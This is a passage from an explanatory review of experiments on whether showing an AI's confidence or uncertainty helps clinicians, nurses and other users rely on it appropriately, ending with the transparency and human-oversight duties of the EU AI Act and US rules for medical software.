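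The estimate is also imprecise. The gap between −0.12 and −0.29 is 0.17 in favour of showing confidence, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.11 to 0.45 if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The data are therefore compatible with a small harm, no effect or a medium-sized benefit.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers recorded only whether an experiment showed people the AI's confidence, not how good the confidence values were. Misleading labels like those in the experiment by Fregosi and colleagues would count the same as the carefully checked estimates that produced a small gain in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues. We can learn little about good or bad estimates from an average over both. Li and Steyvers avoided this problem by varying, within one task, how well the AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones. People did better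 with the AI whose confidence separated them better.

Participants also had few chances to learn what the AI's confidence meant. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had one session of about 30 questions, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten of the papers included feedback. The effect size for the person and AI together, relative to the better of the two alone, was *g* = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it.

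The evidence for that difference is tentative, and no study had assigned feedback at random. The contrast was stronger where the AI explained its output, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Berger and colleagues argue that people need to see outcomes before they can use information such as explanations to judge an AI's reliability. The same may plausibly be true of confidence values, but their analysis didn't test it. Even if they are right, many doctors work without such feedback.

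*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also points out that the experiments predate frontier language models and mostly involved classifiers. Results had already improved within the period of the review, and *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall gain or loss compared with the better of person and AI.

But newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (October 2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). People working with AI did better when it explained itself, which the earlier review did not find, and when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Both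 findings again come from comparisons between studies.

In one experiment in the 2024 review, a model estimated how confident a person would be about each image. It classified the images on which its own confidence was higher and deferred to the person on the rest. Together they classified 84% of images correctly, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the model alone.

The advice to de-emphasise confidence displays is reasonable if it means that researchers should stop testing whether simply adding a confidence number to a screen helps. It should not discourage experiments that vary the quality of the number, people's chance to learn from it or their ability to act on it. The meta-analysis could not examine the number's quality or people's ability to act on it, and the evidence on learning is only suggestive.

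### Dermatologists and a doubtful machine

Most participants in experiments on confidence displays are members of the public doing unfamiliar tasks. Professionals know more, but they may not act on a machine's stated uncertainty.

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, had 116 clinicians judge whether images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The clinicians first worked alone, then saw an AI's diagnosis, and finally saw the diagnosis with an explanation and the AI's confidence, which the researchers had recalibrated. Working alone, the clinicians were 66.2% accurate, with melanomas and moles given equal weight.

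| | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis, explanation and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Trust when the AI's confidence was high (1 to 10) | 6.74 | 6.95 |
| Trust when the AI's confidence was low (1 to 10) | 6.67 | 6.96 |
| Agreement with the AI | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement when the AI was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |

The fuller display significantly raised clinicians' trust and agreement, but not their diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians did not become noticeably more selective about when to agree, since their agreement with wrong diagnoses also rose, though that increase could be due to chance. Measuring only trust would have made the display look successful, even though it had no clear benefit for diagnosis.

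Clinicians' trust was almost the same for high-confidence and low-confidence diagnoses, even when they could see the difference. They may have ignored the confidence values, but trust ratings can't establish this, because a clinician might trust an AI that reports low confidence about a difficult mole and then examine the mole more carefully. The ratings also depended heavily on whether clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they didn't.

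The clinicians' self-confidence is only weak evidence that they used the AI's confidence values. When these values were displayed, self-confidence averaged 7.82 if the AI's confidence was high and 7.69 if it was low. That difference is statistically significant, but it is only 0.06 points larger than the difference when the values were hidden. The clinicians and the AI may have found the same images hard.

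In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), Küper, Lodde and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 skin lesions on a scale from "definitely benign" to "definitely malignant", then showed them an AI's rating and let them revise their own. The AI was right on 19 of the 24, and the dermatologists knew it was about 80% accurate.

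Dermatologists switched to the right answer in only 10% of the cases where they were wrong and the AI was right (139 of 1,384). They kept the right answer in 86% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong (487 of 569). Their accuracy rose from 64% to 65%, but would have reached 79% if they had accepted every suggestion.

The 10% somewhat understates the AI's influence, because the researchers counted ratings near the middle of the scale as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a cancer did not count as having switched. The researchers also chose the AI's position on the scale at random within a narrow range, so it did not help the dermatologists identify the AI's errors. The result therefore does not show that dermatologists reject good confidence values. The pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's experiment who knew only their aid's overall reliability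 also had no help in identifying its errors.

Dermatologists who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. Raising their trust would therefore probably make them agree with the AI more often without making them better at judging when to agree. This might still improve diagnoses when the AI is this much more accurate than its users, but it would do harm with a worse AI.

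### Whether professionals can read the display

People can't use a machine's stated uncertainty well if they misread it. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* tested this with 12 ward managers or deputies and four nurses at a hospital. They used a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent. A line showed the most likely value, and a shaded band around it showed the other values that were possible according to the forecast. Users could press an information button to read that a wider band meant more uncertainty.

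The researchers asked participants to name particular days on the chart and scored their answers from 0 to 1, deducting points for missing a correct day or naming a wrong one. A third version also compared past forecasts with what had happened.

| | No band | Band | Band and past forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days that needed a change of staff | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding days with the least uncertain care needs | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
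| Finding days with the most uncertain absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants were almost perfect at finding the days that needed action, but they often failed to find the most and least uncertain days. The band still lowered their confidence.

Participants had little opportunity in this test to use the uncertainty band to improve their staffing decisions. The software already highlighted the days that needed action, and no question required participants to decide differently because a forecast was uncertain. A better test would have them decide whether to keep an extra nurse on call when the band was wide. The drop in confidence could then be useful if it led planners to arrange cover on the right days.

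The study also tested explanations of the software's suggested changes to the schedule. With explanations, the professionals spent a larger share of their time looking at the suggestions and a smaller share looking at the schedule, but they accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without them.

In *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025) gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students AI diagnostic recommendations with no, moderate or high information about uncertainty. Both moderate and high information gave participants a better-calibrated understanding of the AI and improved their mental workload. A statistical analysis linked these two changes to more appropriate reliance.

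Jaki and colleagues conclude that a moderate amount of information works best, but the argument for a moderate amount is less clear than the argument for providing some information. A high level of information did not make the AI seem more transparent, but perceived transparency was also the only factor that did not explain appropriate reliance. This kind of analysis can show that the results fit a particular chain of causes, but it can't rule out other explanations for the link between understanding and reliance.

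### Expertise, time pressure and liability

Expertise can make people less willing to follow a machine without making them measurably better at using its advice. In the study by Küper and colleagues, dermatologists with more years of experience trusted and relied on the AI less. Yet those with more than five years of experience gained about as much accuracy from it (1.1 points) as those with less (0.7 points).

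The pattern was slightly different in the melanoma study, where clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy (examining skin through a special magnifier) tended to gain more from the explained diagnoses, although the correlation was weak (0.2). Those who rarely used the technique did best with the plain diagnosis and lost the most accuracy when it came with an explanation and a confidence level. Chanda and colleagues built the explanations from specialist terms, which may be why specialists benefited.

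These results don't show that experts need more or less information about uncertainty than non-experts, and a job title is a poor guide to whether someone has information the machine lacks. In the 2024 meta-analysis, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, and the difference was the same for experts and non-experts (−0.23).

People under time pressure have little chance to study a detailed signal, so they have reason to want a simple one. In Bustamante and Bliss's engine-alarm experiment, the two-colour alarm helped most when participants were busiest. Strong and colleagues found that some explanations of medical AI increased mental effort or encouraged over-reliance. Either effect would be a greater problem in an emergency department than in a laboratory.

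Asking hurried doctors to think harder about an AI's suggestions is not enough. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Sakamoto, Harada and Shimizu (2024) gave 20 physicians the histories of 20 patients, each with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. Half the lists contained the correct diagnosis. The physicians had three minutes per patient, and ten of them also had to judge whether the correct diagnosis was on the list.

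The ten physicians asked to judge whether the AI's list contained the right diagnosis thought it did in 87% of cases where it was there and in 64% of cases where it wasn't. Their own diagnoses were right 41.5% of the time, compared with 46% for physicians who weren't asked to make this judgment, a difference that could be due to chance. The AI had given no sign of its confidence, so the question prompted doubt without giving the physicians anything to base it on. Both groups had three minutes, so the experiment can't show whether more time would have helped.

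Liability could change what people do even when they understand a stated probability correctly. Suppose a patient's scan indicates a 5% chance of cancer, and missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary test. By the same rule as for alarms, a doctor who weighs only the harm to the patient should order a test when the chance of cancer is above about 9%, so this patient would not get one. If fear of a lawsuit makes a miss seem 40 times as bad, the cutoff falls to about 2%, and the doctor orders the test.

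Fear of blame can also have the opposite effect. A doctor who expects to be held responsible for following faulty software may ignore its advice even when its confidence is high. It is hard to tell which effect is stronger, because researchers have seldom measured either. Strong and colleagues found that studies often discussed accountability but rarely tested its effects. Experiments in which participants face no consequences for a wrong answer are a weak basis for predicting what doctors will do when they can be held responsible.

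### The duty to inform

Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for the organisations and professionals using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. High-risk systems include many medical devices and software that ranks job applicants. Each system's instructions must state how accurate it is and describe foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm.

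Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The system's design must also help them remain aware that people tend to rely on automated output too much.

The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

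In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, provided that health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations and don't have to rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. Strong and colleagues note that the FDA's guiding principles on transparency for devices that use machine learning also emphasise the performance of the human and the AI as a team.

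Both systems rest on the assumption that a professional who has the right information can catch the machine's mistakes. The evidence supports this only under certain conditions. The ward managers could open an explanation of the shaded band with one click, and many still misread the band. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues knew the AI's overall accuracy, but they rejected its answer in nine out of ten cases where it was right and they were wrong.

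Neither of the EU articles requires a confidence value for each output, so a developer could instead state overall accuracy in the instructions and warn users about over-reliance. That warning would be the same for every scan, which makes it the least useful kind of information, and it would have the same limits as a chatbot's standing notice.

There are reasons for a duty to inform even if the information doesn't make decisions more accurate on average. A hospital needs accuracy figures to choose between products, and a doctor who is responsible for a diagnosis has a fair claim to know how reliable the software is. People also need to know how to stop a system that is plainly failing.

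This evidence does not justify treating a disclosure of uncertainty as a safeguard. Article 14 calls for people who can interpret the output, and a developer can test that before release by showing the real screen to the doctors or planners who will use it. The nurse-scheduling study did this with 16 people and a few questions, and it found a problem that reading the instructions would not have revealed. A fuller test would include cases where the machine is wrong, and count how many errors the users catch and how many right answers they reject.
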